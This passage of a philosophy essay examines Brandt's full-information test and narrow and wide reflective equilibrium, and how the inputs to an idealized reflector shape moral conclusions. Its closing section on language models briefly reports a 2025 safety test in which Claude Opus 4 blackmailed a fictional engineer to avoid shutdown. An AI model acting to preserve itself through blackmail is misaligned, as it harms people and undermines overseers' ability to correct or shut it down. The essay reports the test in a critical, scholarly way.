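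The effect is small. In one laboratory experiment, 1,003 people gave repeated wrongs an average rating of 68.7 and new ones 70.5, where higher numbers mean more unethical. A headline glanced at on a phone is also far from an ideally vivid representation. Brandt could fairly say that a person who pictured the animals in detail each time would stay angry.

Perhaps so, but Brandt's own learning theory predicts otherwise. If anger is a learned response to the thought of a cruel act, and someone has that thought a hundred times without anything else happening, the anger should fade just as the dread of carpentry does. Brandt wants to say that in the carpenter's case the facts have corrected a mistake, but most people would say that the person who stops feeling angry has gone numb. We would normally distinguish the two by asking whether the feeling was appropriate in the first place, a question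 Brandt has ruled out.

Brandt's best reply is probably that a person who goes numb has stopped representing the facts vividly. By the hundredth repetition, the person is reciting a sentence and no longer picturing the animal, so they are no longer following the procedure. That may well be true of many cases, but the reply requires a way to check vividness other than by how strongly the person reacts. Otherwise, Brandt could treat any loss of feeling he disliked as proof that the person had not represented the facts vividly. He would also need to explain why the same failure doesn't occur when a craving fades.

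Brandt's test requires facts to be represented repeatedly, but it doesn't specify when a curator should stop. The same facts may affect someone differently depending on how often they are repeated. Marta may give up meat after watching the slaughterhouse film once, but if she watches it every evening for a year, she may end up as untroubled as a slaughterhouse worker.

### Vivid facts that distort

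Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), objected that dwelling vividly on a fact can make a person choose worse. An honest civil servant might start taking bribes if he pictured in detail everything the money would buy. Someone who thought hard about the inside of her friends' digestive systems might no longer want to have dinner with them. It seems wrong to call his honesty or her wish to dine with friends irrational on that ground.

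Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, makes much the same complaint with other cases. A man would lose his appetite for tripe if he repeatedly pictured where it comes from. A woman wants to spend her life with her lover, but would lose that desire if she knew every thought the lover has ever had. Hubin doesn't see why that gives her any reason to leave, since she will never know all those thoughts. The facts would remove these desires because the people are squeamish or insecure, and there is no reason to expect reflection to cure the squeamishness instead. Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts, not whether it would.

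Hubin also considers an investor who wants to buy shares in a company that is about to collapse, a case in which the test seems to work. Like Lonnie with his milk, she is wrong only about how to get what she already wants, so correcting her doesn't require a theory of rational intrinsic desires.

One reply to Gibbard is that the civil servant's reflection was one-sided. If he also pictured the trial, his children's faces and the people he would cheat, he might stay honest. This is a fair point about bribery, but it doesn't help with the tripe, because there may be no equally vivid fact in favor of eating it, only a mild pleasure in the taste. Deciding how vivid each fact should be relative to the others also requires some idea of how much each one matters.

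Brandt might also appeal to his rule about the multiplication table. That rule handles one of Hubin's stranger cases, in which vivid awareness of the facts happens to trigger a brain state that eliminates a person's capacity to want anything. It doesn't handle squeamishness, because squeamishness is a response to the thought's content.

So Brandt may have to accept that the desire for tripe is irrational in his sense. Hubin then asks why the man should care. Brandt devoted a chapter to this question and gave two reasons. People are uncomfortable with desires that they know would not survive the facts, and such desires tend to make people worse off. Both reasons are plausible for the smoker, but the man who likes tripe is not obviously worse off and may feel no discomfort. Brandt admitted that the argument "doesn't work" on someone uninterested in happiness or in avoiding that kind of discomfort.

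Some experimental evidence suggests that careful attention can make preferences worse, though it concerns analysis more than vividness. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the trained tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people who look for reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to match.

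A subjectivist can rightly object that students have no duty to like what experts like, but the experiment is still evidence against the idea that thinking more about a thing only makes the original preference better informed. Thinking about the jams seems to have changed which features mattered to the students. A reflector who goes through the available facts one by one may likewise come to give most weight to whichever are easiest to picture.

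### One fact, many representations

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objects that the same fact can be represented in many different words and pictures, which may affect a person's desires differently. Brandt's definition therefore doesn't pick out one set of desires that a person would have after representing the facts. Asking for the *most* vivid representation doesn't solve this problem, because two representations can be equally vivid and still differ. For example, two accurate films of a slaughterhouse, both without narration, could differ because one was shot from the worker's position and the other from the pig's.

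An experiment on charity seems to show how much the form in which facts are presented can matter. For *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to fill in questionnaires and then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. Another group read both and gave only $1.43. The extra facts seem to have made people less generous towards the same child.

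The result may not be reliable. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the comparison between the girl and the statistics with about a thousand Americans and found no difference. We shouldn't rely much on the original figures, or assume that stories always move people more than numbers do. But Velleman's argument doesn't depend on those figures. It requires only that different accurate representations of the same fact sometimes lead to different desires, and the two slaughterhouse films probably have this effect on many viewers.

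Brandt could respond by requiring a desire to survive every accurate way of representing the facts. This would give a definite answer, but the test would be harsh, because almost any desire might fail under some accurate description. Even the desire to have children might fail if the person pictured enough dirty nappies and sleepless nights (Hubin's example, though he grants that there is something to say on the other side). The reflector could instead see all the representations and form one overall reaction, but that reaction may depend on their order and proportion. Or Brandt could accept that some desires are rational under one representation and irrational under another. For a smoker's desire, the answer may be the same under nearly all representations. For Marta it may not be, and then whoever chooses how the facts are represented has some influence over her values without making a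 value judgment.

### Desires that survive

Besides removing desires it ought to spare, Brandt's test fails to remove some that it should. Sennett describes a man who eats compulsively while fully aware of the danger, and an alcoholic who goes on drinking after he has lost his family, his job and his friends. Both know the facts as well as anybody could, yet their cravings persist. Sennett thinks it is speculation at best to insist that they can't really have taken the facts in, and that at worst it assumes what Brandt needs to prove.

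Brandt anticipated this result and accepted it. Some desires, he wrote, may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and "By my definition these qualify as rational." He could add that a rational desire is only one of many desires a person has. The alcoholic also wants his family back, and that desire would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts too. Nothing in the definition implies that drinking is good for him on the whole. This reply weakens the objection, but the craving still counts fully, and if desires are weighed by strength, it may outweigh the others.

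A similar problem arises with pointless desires. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, takes a case from Derek Parfit in which a drug gives a person an intense wish each morning for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the supply is unlimited. Raibley uses the case against theories that rely on people's actual desires, but it seems to work against Brandt as well. The person already knows everything about the injections, and picturing them again would not obviously change the drug's effect. Raibley's solution is to base well-being on what people value rather than what they merely want. Hubin would be less troubled by the case. He thinks that a woman who wants to hold a saucer of mud for no further reason does have a reason to hold one, however odd we find her.

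*Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt's process separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, and that he mistakes this for a distinction between rational and irrational desires. This fits the bitten girl and the hoarder rather well. But if the process reliably removed phobias and compulsions, someone choosing inputs for a reflector might still want to use it, whether it makes desires rational or only healthy. The alcoholic's case is a reason to doubt that it is reliable. Sennett also objects that Brandt took only the factual parts of existing therapies. A treatment that works with a trusted therapist, praise and relaxation may not work without them.

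Another objection, which Raibley reports is common, is that a person's idealized counterpart might differ so much from her that its preferences are no guide to her good. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a tension between two principles: that how things go for someone depends on what that person desires, and that it depends on how well the person grasps the facts. The notes credit the philosopher Don Loeb with the challenge that theories like Brandt's can't accommodate both. This is less of a problem for Brandt than for Firth or Railton, because his reflector learns only what is publicly available. But a person who had spent years vividly confronting every desire she has might still become very different from the person she was.

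Sennett suggests a more modest classification. Desires that would change under the facts are irrational, desires that the facts would create or strengthen are rational, and desires that the facts would not affect are neither. Brandt allowed only the first two categories and, as Sennett complains, gave no argument for leaving out the third. If the third is included, the alcoholic's craving no longer counts as rational just because the facts fail to change it. But much of what people care about may then be neither rational nor irrational, and the reflector would need something besides facts to assess those desires.

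## The person's own principles or every rival argument: narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium gives the reflector moral judgments and principles as well as facts. It also raises the question of how many rival principles the reflector should consider, which Brandt could avoid. John Rawls's narrow and wide versions of the method differ on this question.

### Rawls's two versions

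Rawls drew the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wanted to state the principles behind a person's sense of justice, much as a linguist tries to state the rules behind a speaker's sense of what is grammatical. But someone who reads a good statement of their own principles may start to judge differently, especially if they can see what led their earlier judgment astray, so their final view may depend on which statements they read.

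People reach a narrow equilibrium if they see only principles that match their existing judgments "except for minor discrepancies". The result describes their sense of justice more or less as it already was. To reach a wide equilibrium, they would have to consider every set of principles they might plausibly adjust their judgments to fit, together with "all relevant philosophical arguments". Their sense of justice might then change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy was concerned with the wide version.

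Rawls first used the words "narrow" and "wide" in "The Independence of Moral Theory" (1975). Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, compares the two passages and finds only slight differences. The later one has people consider "other plausible conceptions" and assess the grounds for them, and it treats the survey of all reasonable arguments as an unreachable limit. As the next best thing, Rawls proposed studying the main conceptions in the philosophical tradition and refining the most promising. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the selection to whoever decided which books belong to the tradition.

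Mikhail also points out that Rawls regarded both versions as parts of human psychology. The theorist observes which principles people would accept after hearing the alternatives. If a utilitarian (someone who thinks we should maximize total well-being) reads *A Theory of Justice* and changes her mind, Rawls's theory can describe the change, but whether her new view is better than her old one is a separate question.

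### The case for narrow inputs

The main advantage of a narrow equilibrium is that the person can recognize it as their own. If somebody had to act for Marta, the meat-eater, using a tidied version of her principles, she could compare that version with what she already thinks and object to anything strange.

Nobody has to choose what she reads either. Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* quotes the philosopher Michael DePaul on a conservative form of the method, in which people revise their judgments only to remove conflicts and according to how strongly they held each one at the start. Given those judgments, DePaul wrote, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. He rejected this form of the method, but his remark might encourage anyone who distrusts the people who would otherwise choose what she reads.

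Catherine Elgin gives a different reason for staying close to a person's initial judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she worries that a set of beliefs may fit together only because the person has ignored whatever counts against it. If initial judgments get some priority, the result depends on more than how well the beliefs fit together. Elgin thinks people need a reason to give up these judgments, but not that they should always keep them.

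However, somebody still has to decide which of the person's judgments to include in the narrow inputs. Rawls left out hesitant judgments. Knight objects with an example in which two principles, P and Q, each give a verdict on the same ten cases. He weakly accepts all ten of P's verdicts. He is certain of one of Q's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. If he follows Rawls and discards his weak judgments, Q matches one of the remaining judgments and P matches none, so Q wins even though he accepted P's verdict in every case. The *Encyclopedia* describes someone with far-right convictions who also feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Rawls's rule would remove the faint judgments before the person could find out whether any principle supported them.

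### Brandt's charge of prejudice

In a passage that Weissbord quotes, Richard Brandt wrote that the search for equilibrium might be no more than "a reshuffling of moral prejudices". A firm conviction shows only that a person has it, and most people hold the moral convictions they were raised with. Making those convictions consistent adds no evidence that they are right. Novelists make their stories consistent too, and Brandt asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. Peter Singer similarly suspected that many moral judgments come from "discarded religious systems" and "warped views of sex and bodily functions".

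The charge against narrow equilibrium seems hard to answer. A slaveholder who removed the inconsistencies from his opinions might end up with a better organized defence of slavery.

Brandt thought the wide version was little better, and he asked whether people preferred it because it seemed more sophisticated. But a reflector with wide inputs can read Brandt and Singer. Singer notes that people object more to pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than to diverting the trolley so that it kills someone else. He explains this by our evolutionary history, in which people could kill by pushing but not by throwing a switch, and he sees no moral importance in that difference. A reflector who finds this convincing can stop relying on the reaction, but one seeking narrow equilibrium might never hear the argument.

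Brandt could respond that the reflector will assess Singer's argument using other judgments from the same upbringing. He would be right, so wide inputs can't guarantee an escape from prejudice. But they give the person a chance to discover particular prejudices, which most people don't get from consistency alone.

### The case for wide inputs, and a worry about it

Knight thinks that merely tidying up our existing views would waste most of the method's critical power. It would assume that we start an inquiry with as much of the moral truth as we will ever have. Following DePaul, he prefers a "radical" form, in which people may revise any judgment when reflection suggests it, however strongly they held it. They may also combine parts of several theories instead of accepting a single theory whole.

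In Knight's version, the inputs include experiences as well as arguments. A white middle-class man might watch a film about the lives of black working-class women, because his own life has probably given him a one-sided view. Knight also wants people to learn how others judge, including people in other societies, and to ask what explains the differences. The individual still makes the final decision, which partly answers the worry that wide inputs replace a person's values with somebody else's. This answer is weaker when a curator picks the film, because to choose experiences that would correct a bias, the curator must already have a view about which way the person is biased.

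A more serious worry is that argument can lead people away from sound judgments. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify a moral view. Suppose someone calmly and confidently judges that killing at random is morally required. Unless we exclude judgments that people have no good reason to hold, this counts as a considered judgment and enters the process on the same terms as the judgment that killing at random is wrong. The person might then revise their other judgments and principles to fit it.

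Kelly and McGrath's example concerns a terrible starting point, but the same problem can also arise for someone who starts well. Suppose she is certain that it would be wrong to torture a prisoner to entertain a crowd. She then meets an argument that the crowd's pleasure would outweigh the prisoner's pain if the crowd were large enough. Each premise seems plausible to her, and she can't find the mistake. She could reach equilibrium either by rejecting a premise because the conclusion is monstrous or by accepting the conclusion. If she had good reason for her original certainty, accepting the conclusion would make her worse informed about morality, but her beliefs may fit together just as well as before.

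A defender of wide inputs will point out that the reader should also see the best replies to the argument. Those replies help if they persuade her, but the strongest reply isn't always the one people find most convincing. Narrow inputs would have protected her from the argument, but they would also have kept the random killer from seeing any argument against killing.

Kelly and McGrath suggest excluding unjustified judgments, which would remove the random killer's. According to the *Encyclopedia*, defenders of the method mostly refuse to do this, because someone would have to decide which judgments were justified before the reflection that was supposed to settle it. T. M. Scanlon answers that we can admit that a person searched conscientiously for equilibrium and still deny that their conclusions are justified, after looking at where they started and how they revised. This answer is reasonable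 for an onlooker but less useful to someone who has agreed in advance to act on whatever the reflector concludes.

### What one argument does

A formal model makes it easier to see what an argument contributes. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent a moral topic as a set of sentences with their negations and a list of valid arguments that connect them. A person with a complete position accepts or rejects every sentence. The position is consistent if the person never accepts all the premises of an argument while rejecting its conclusion.

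Suppose Marta is considering three sentences:

- p: It is wrong to cause animals pain for no good reason.
- q: Intensive farming causes animals pain for no good reason.
- r: Intensive farming is wrong.

She can accept or reject each of p, q and r, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete positions. If the model contains no arguments, all eight are consistent. Adding the argument from p and q to r rules out accepting p and q while rejecting r, leaving seven.

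Three of the seven remaining positions differ from the excluded one on only one sentence. If Marta held the excluded position, she could accept that intensive farming is wrong, decide that causing animals pain for no good reason isn't wrong after all, or decide that cheap food is a good reason. The argument shows that she has to change something, but not which sentence. It can also lead her from rejecting the conclusion to rejecting a premise. If she accepts p, rejects r and has no opinion about q, her position now implies that q is false. She would have reached a conclusion about what happens on farms, or about what justifies it, from her confidence that farming is acceptable.

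Wide inputs usually add new sentences as well as new arguments, so they don't always reduce the number of options. If Marta also hears of a principle she had never considered, and nothing connects it to the other three sentences, there are sixteen complete positions. Her original argument excludes two of them, which leaves fourteen consistent positions, more than she had before she read anything.

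### How the model chooses a position

Beisbart and colleagues then give the reflector a way to choose. The reflector has a set of commitments, C, and a theory, T, which is a consistent set of principles. The commitments may conflict with one another in ways that take an argument to reveal. The model scores each combination by how well it satisfies three aims, given the initial commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = a × A(C, T) + s × S(T) + f × F(C | C₀)

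The weights a, s and f are not negative and add up to 1. In the formulas below, N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one.

- **Account (A)** measures how well the theory matches the commitments. A = 1 − (d/N)², where d increases by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory settles but on which the reflector has no commitment.
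- **Systematicity (S)** rewards a theory that derives a lot from a few principles. S = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)², where k is the number of principles and m is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves. A theory with no principles scores 0.
- **Faithfulness (F)** measures how much of the starting point survives. F = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of initial commitments that the reflector has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

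The reflector first chooses the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The process always stops, because the number of combinations is finite and the score never falls.

The main examples use seven sentences and weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4, so the reflector can't consistently accept both 1 and 2.

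Even a process that rewards faithfulness to initial commitments can replace a person's own principle with a new one. In one example, the reflector starts with sentences 2, 3, 4 and 5, which conflict because 2 rules out 4. If sentence 1 becomes the only principle, the reflector gives up only sentence 2, and the final score is about 0.998. If sentence 2 is the principle, the best result gives up both 3 and 4 and scores about 0.992. The reflector therefore rejects sentence 2 and settles on sentence 1, which was not an initial commitment.

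Another reflector starts with sentences 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A theory based on sentence 1 and one based on sentence 2 now score the same, so the model chooses between them at random. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the reflector first adopts 2 and 3 as principles and later drops 3, first as a principle and then as a commitment. No argument in the model counts against 3 once the reflector has accepted 2. The reflector gives it up because one principle is simpler than two, and because a commitment that the theory doesn't imply lowers the account score. Dropping this commitment gains a/49 for account and loses 3f/49 for faithfulness, so it raises the total score only if account has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. If f were 0.15 instead of 0.10, with the difference taken from systematicity, the reflector would have kept the judgment. Evidently, people can lose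 a sound judgment because they like tidy theories, even if they never meet a misleading argument.

If that reflector had started by rejecting sentence 6 instead of accepting it, the tie would have disappeared and sentence 1 would have won.

Beisbart and colleagues call this a model of narrow equilibrium because it lacks the separate background theories that Norman Daniels emphasized. But the reflector compares every consistent theory that the sentences allow, which is closer to what Rawls wanted from the wide version. The model leaves out things that make real arguments persuasive, such as a striking example or a famous author.

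### How much the starting point matters

Brandt complains that the method is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the weights, since more weight on faithfulness keeps people closer to where they began. This is a fair answer about conservatism, but it doesn't remove the influence of upbringing. Even if faithfulness had no weight and the other two weights kept their proportions, someone who started with sentences 3, 4 and 5 would still settle on sentence 1, and someone who started with 5, 6 and 7 would settle on sentence 2, both with perfect scores.

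It is also unclear who should set the weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider fixing them as part of the method, varying them with the topic, and leaving them to the person. The last option covers more of the ways people actually change their minds, but it gives less guidance.

They tested the model with 500 random sets of starting commitments, and the process reached a state with the highest possible score in 95% of cases. When they kept the original four starting sets and varied the weights at random, the figure was 88%. These results show that step-by-step adjustment usually finds a best state for a particular starting point and set of weights, but not that different people would find the same one.

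Brun, Betz and Beisbart's *Reflective equilibrium* (2025) summarizes later simulations by Andreas Freivogel, who examined that question directly by running the same model on a much larger scale. A single starting point fairly often led to a single result. Two reflectors with different starting points reached the same result much less often, but their positions generally moved closer together and were less likely to be incompatible at the end than at the beginning. There were also far fewer equilibrium positions than possible starting positions, so the method doesn't let people justify whatever they like. Freivogel concludes that several positions may be justified. That is probably acceptable in a theory of justification, but it is awkward for anyone who needs one answer to act on.

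Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was guaranteed to reach one. Their later work, which Brun and colleagues also describe, adds communication. Each reflector learns a rule for classifying examples and can see how others classified the same ones, mainly to break ties. Groups with more connections were more likely to agree on a principle. Other people's judgments are therefore an influential input, as Knight would expect, but a mistake could spread through such a group as easily as a correct judgment.

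The connections between arguments also matter. Richard Lohse modelled citizens with different moral doctrines who have to proceed piecemeal because they can't examine every possible theory. The citizens were more likely to agree on a conception of justice when more of their doctrines implied it. This is unsurprising, but it suggests that one new argument linking a doctrine to a shared principle could sometimes promote agreement more than a long list of objections to the doctrine.

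Folke Tersman would restrict the inputs instead. He argues that when equally competent people disagree about a moral judgment, neither side should use it as a considered judgment. Removing disputed judgments makes it less likely that people will reach radically different equilibria. But Tersman acknowledges that each person then has fewer judgments for choosing between theories, and is more likely to find that several theories fit them equally well.

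## Adding background theories from science and philosophy

Tersman hopes to reduce disagreement by taking disputed judgments away from the reflector. Norman Daniels, an American political philosopher, wanted to give the reflector background theories about what people are like, how societies work and what morality is for.

### Three sets of beliefs

In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, Daniels (1996) objected to the common picture of a moral theory as a set of judgments plus the principles that account for them. On this picture, two people with different but equally consistent views have little basis for arguing with each other. One of them could insist that certain judgments or principles need no support, but Daniels found that unattractive. He also thought consistency was not enough, since a person's judgments may only reflect "class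 or cultural background, self-interest, or historical accident".

He therefore defined wide reflective equilibrium as coherence among three sets of one person's beliefs:

(a) considered moral judgments,

(b) moral principles, and

(c) relevant background theories.

Cunningham (2014) points out in *Rawlsian Reflective Equilibrium* that a person can start with any of the lettered sets and move between them in any order. For the beliefs to cohere, they must not contradict each other, and some must support or explain others.

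Daniels took his examples of background theories from Rawls's argument about justice. A theory of the person describes people as moral agents. In Rawls's version, they are free and equal, have a sense of justice, and can form and revise their own ideas of a good life. A theory of procedural justice explains what makes a decision procedure fair. A theory of the role of morality explains what moral principles do in a society, such as giving citizens a public way to settle disputes. General social theory covers how people and institutions behave. Haji (1983), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium Theory and Moral Justification*, explains that the empirical theories mostly matter indirectly, by limiting which theories of the person or of morality's role a reflector can reasonably accept.

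It isn't clear that Rawls had all this in mind. Mikhail finds significant differences between the two accounts, and the Harvard seminar handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) notes that Rawls meant his 1975 paper to show that moral theory is largely independent of questions about meaning and personal identity. But Daniels's version has become standard.

### The independence constraint

A background theory is useful only if it gives a principle support that the principle didn't already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of how a theory can fail to do this.

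Suppose a woman is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and she adopts the principle that society must prevent this. She then supports the principle with two background theories. The first is that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice. The second is hard determinism, here the view that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together, the theories imply that nobody should be badly off at all, so the principle seems to gain a good deal of support.

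But suppose she believes in hard determinism only because she is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. Without that conviction, she would have no reason to accept determinism, and the other theory alone would let people become very badly off through their own choices. She has used one judgment twice, so the two theories together give it no independent support. This would be different if she had come to believe in determinism by studying physics or the brain.

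Daniels's independence constraint requires the considered judgments that constrain the background theories to be "to some significant degree disjoint" from those that constrain the moral principles, so some overlap is acceptable. Knight defends a stricter version, in which no judgment may constrain both.

Daniels was worried about coincidence as well as circular reasoning. A principle might match all of someone's judgments by accident, just as every coin in a person's pocket might happen to be copper. Scientists can tell a law from a coincidence partly by asking whether the generalization fits with neighbouring theories, and Daniels wanted background theories to play the same part in ethics. Michael DePaul thought that a person could expose such accidents just by considering enough cases. He added that someone who made up background theories to suit her moral judgments wouldn't be following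 the method. That is true if she does this deliberately, but people don't always know why they find a theory convincing.

The philosopher D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to hold back some judgments when choosing principles, so they can present those judgments later as independent support. Knight answers that any judgment that bears on the principles already counts when people choose them, so nobody can save it for later.

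Fanselow raises a more serious objection in a doctoral dissertation. If only some of a person's judgments constrain the principles, the principles may contradict the other judgments even at equilibrium. Fanselow considers this decisive, but Daniels could require the principles to be consistent with every judgment and still refuse to count the same judgment twice as support. The Harvard handout objects, with some justification, that Daniels never makes clear what "constrains" means, and reading it as "supports" removes most of the difficulty. The constraint is still demanding in practice, because anyone checking a reflector's conclusions has to know why the reflector accepted each theory, which a list of the theories won't show.

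### What theories do to principles and judgments

Background theories can support a principle the reflector is considering. Rawls asked which principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, among other things. Rawls's theory of the person gives a reason to care what people would choose in such an odd situation. If people are free and equal, nobody should be able to bargain for better terms because they happen to be rich or clever, and the veil prevents that. The principle of equal liberties then has support beyond its match with judgments about particular cases. Daniels argued that this support meets his constraint, because the theory doesn't merely restate those judgments.

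Theories can also show that a principle is infeasible. Rawls required that people who grew up under a conception of justice be able to stay committed to it without too much strain. A reflector might be attracted to the principle that parents should care no more about their own children than about anyone else's. If psychologists found that children raised without special attachments rarely learn to care about anybody, a society could not sustain this principle for more than a generation or so.

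Rawls's own theory had trouble passing this test. He came to believe that people who reason freely will always disagree about religion and philosophy. His argument that citizens would stay committed to his principles had relied on the value of autonomy. Many citizens could reasonably reject that value, so he had to rebuild the argument.

G. A. Cohen thought that facts of this kind have no place in an account of justice. In his view they help us decide which rules to adopt, but a principle that nobody could live by might still be a correct statement of what justice requires. This distinction seems useful for choosing a reflector's inputs. Facts about feasibility matter to a reflector who is asked what rules people should live under, but they may only hinder one who is asked what would be ideal.

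Finally, a theory can undermine a judgment by explaining where it came from. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, gives the example of a theory of framing effects, which are changes in people's answers caused by the wording of a question. Suppose a man approves of a medical programme when he hears that 200 of 600 patients will live, but rejects the same programme when he hears that 400 will die. Once he learns that the wording caused the difference, he has good reason to distrust both reactions and reconsider the programme.

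Every judgment has some cause, so explaining a judgment's origin discredits it only if the explanation also shows that the cause has nothing to do with whether the judgment is right. This is easy to show with framing, because hardly anyone thinks that a programme becomes better when somebody describes it differently. It is much harder with Singer's evolutionary explanation of the footbridge case. Biology might explain people's reaction, but it can't establish that the difference between pushing someone and throwing a switch is morally unimportant. Singer has to add that claim, which his opponents deny.

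Similar doubts apply to the rule that judgments a person makes when upset don't count as considered judgments. The rule rests on a theory about when people judge badly, and that theory may be mistaken, since an outraged person might sometimes notice a serious wrong that a calm person would miss. The Harvard handout suggests putting the theory among the background theories, where the reflector can revise it, instead of filtering out the judgments beforehand. Fanselow, following DePaul, would exclude only judgments made in conditions that the person herself considers unreliable, so if she thinks grief has taught her something, she can use what she learned.

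### Disputed theories

However, experts disagree about most of these theories, and several of them contain moral beliefs. For example, the claim that people are free and equal in Rawls's sense is not a psychological finding. In an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Daniels accepts that the theories are partly moral and presents this as part of the design. If wholly non-moral theories could justify Rawls's choice procedure, his principles would rest on an independent foundation, whereas Rawls and Daniels wanted them to rest on the coherence of the whole. But he also acknowledges that some of Rawls's arguments against utilitarianism would be weaker if the procedure changed. According to Haji, Daniels conceded that a different procedure would be acceptable if it followed from better background theories.

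So a curator could influence the result by supplying one theory of the person and leaving out another. Suppose two copies of a reflector are considering whether small gains to a great many people can justify a heavy loss to one person. The first copy learns that people are separate agents, each with one life to lead, and concludes that the gains can't justify the loss. The second copy learns a theory like Derek Parfit's, on which a person's survival consists in psychological connections that can weaken over the years. The boundaries between lives may then seem less important to it, and moving a burden from one person to another may seem more like moving it between parts of one life. The second copy could well approve of the trade.

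Marta, the meat-eater, would have the same problem with theories of the role of morality. Pigs have at best an indirect claim on her if morality exists to set terms of cooperation among those who can keep agreements, but a direct one if its role is to protect anyone who can suffer. What she learned about farms would not settle which theory she should accept.

Supplying every relevant theory would avoid having to choose among them, but the number of theories grows quickly because each depends on others. A theory of the person depends on the philosophy of mind, which depends on metaphysics, and so on. The Harvard handout remarks that Daniels may have "smuggled all the rest of philosophy" into the process. It also quotes T. M. Scanlon's worry that such a broad method becomes a truism, because it amounts to advising people to consider the arguments for every view and judge them on their merits.

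Defenders reply that critics have no neutral alternative. Brandt wanted to rely on facts, logic and desires, but the society that shaped people's moral judgments also shaped their desires. Wide equilibrium at least makes its assumptions explicit, so the reflector can criticize them. Fanselow makes a related point using Otto Neurath's image, borrowed by the philosopher W. V. Quine, of sailors who must rebuild their boat plank by plank while staying afloat. People can examine a belief only by using their other beliefs, so they examine it most thoroughly when they use all the relevant ones. Knight adds that the reflector should consider each moral theory together with its own background theories and treat the rivals equally.

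This is a good answer to the complaint about hidden assumptions, and a curator who followed Knight's advice would have to show the reflector both theories of the person. But the reflector might find both coherent and then choose whichever seemed more natural, perhaps because of how they were brought up. Rawls eventually gave up the idea that everyone would reach the same wide equilibrium, and hoped instead that people could share part of it for different reasons. A Kantian, a follower of John Stuart Mill and a religious believer who thinks faith must be free might all agree that citizens can form and revise their own ideas of a good life. Such agreement would make the reflector's background theory matter less. Where it is missing, someone could at least repeat the reflection with the rival theory to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

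### Wide equilibrium and language models

Two recent papers apply Daniels's scheme to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Brophy compares it with the methods that developers use to align models with human values. Developers collect rough human judgments, filter them, propose general principles and repeatedly revise the model's behaviour, which looks rather like the search for equilibrium. Brophy's main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticizes and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles. He argues that the resemblance is incomplete because the principles change the model's answers, but a conflict with a firm judgment doesn't lead the model to revise the principles. He recommends making them revisable.

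Brophy makes a reasonable case that the two processes have a similar structure, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether revisable principles would make a model behave better. He cites a 2025 safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The test shows that the model's training had not made it reliably harmless, but it gives no evidence that a search for wide equilibrium would have. It's also unclear whose equilibrium it would be, since Daniels described coherence among one person's beliefs, while a developer combines the judgments of many raters with principles that its own staff may have written.

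Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models could support "a computational version of wide reflective equilibrium" by comparing principles, producing counterexamples, pointing out inconsistent judgments and restating a conflict from several points of view. Models can clearly do such tasks, and a human reflector could use the results, but this does not show that the reflector would reach a better equilibrium. Neuman discusses the idea only briefly and does not work out a procedure.

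Neuman's more developed warning is that training may teach a model to acknowledge every perspective, avoid offence and recommend compromise, so that it sounds wise whether or not the compromise is justified. He calls this "alignment-induced consensus". A single moderate answer can hide that people hold several incompatible views, and a reflector who relied on it might wrongly think a dispute was over.

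Neuman proposes two ways to test for this but reports no results. Researchers could compare a model before and after the training that shapes its manner. If its moral answers became less varied and used more universal-sounding language, the training would probably be responsible for the apparent agreement. Researchers could also describe invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, with given incomes and health, and then add familiar labels to the same groups. A model whose decisions changed only when the labels appeared would be reacting to cultural associations rather than to the facts about who was worse off.

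If a reflector gets both moral judgments and background theories from the same model, the two may agree because they came from the same text and training, which could violate the independence constraint. The reflector would then be in much the same position as the woman who believed in determinism because she already thought that nobody should be very badly off, but would find the problem harder to notice.

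## Giving the reflector curated summaries

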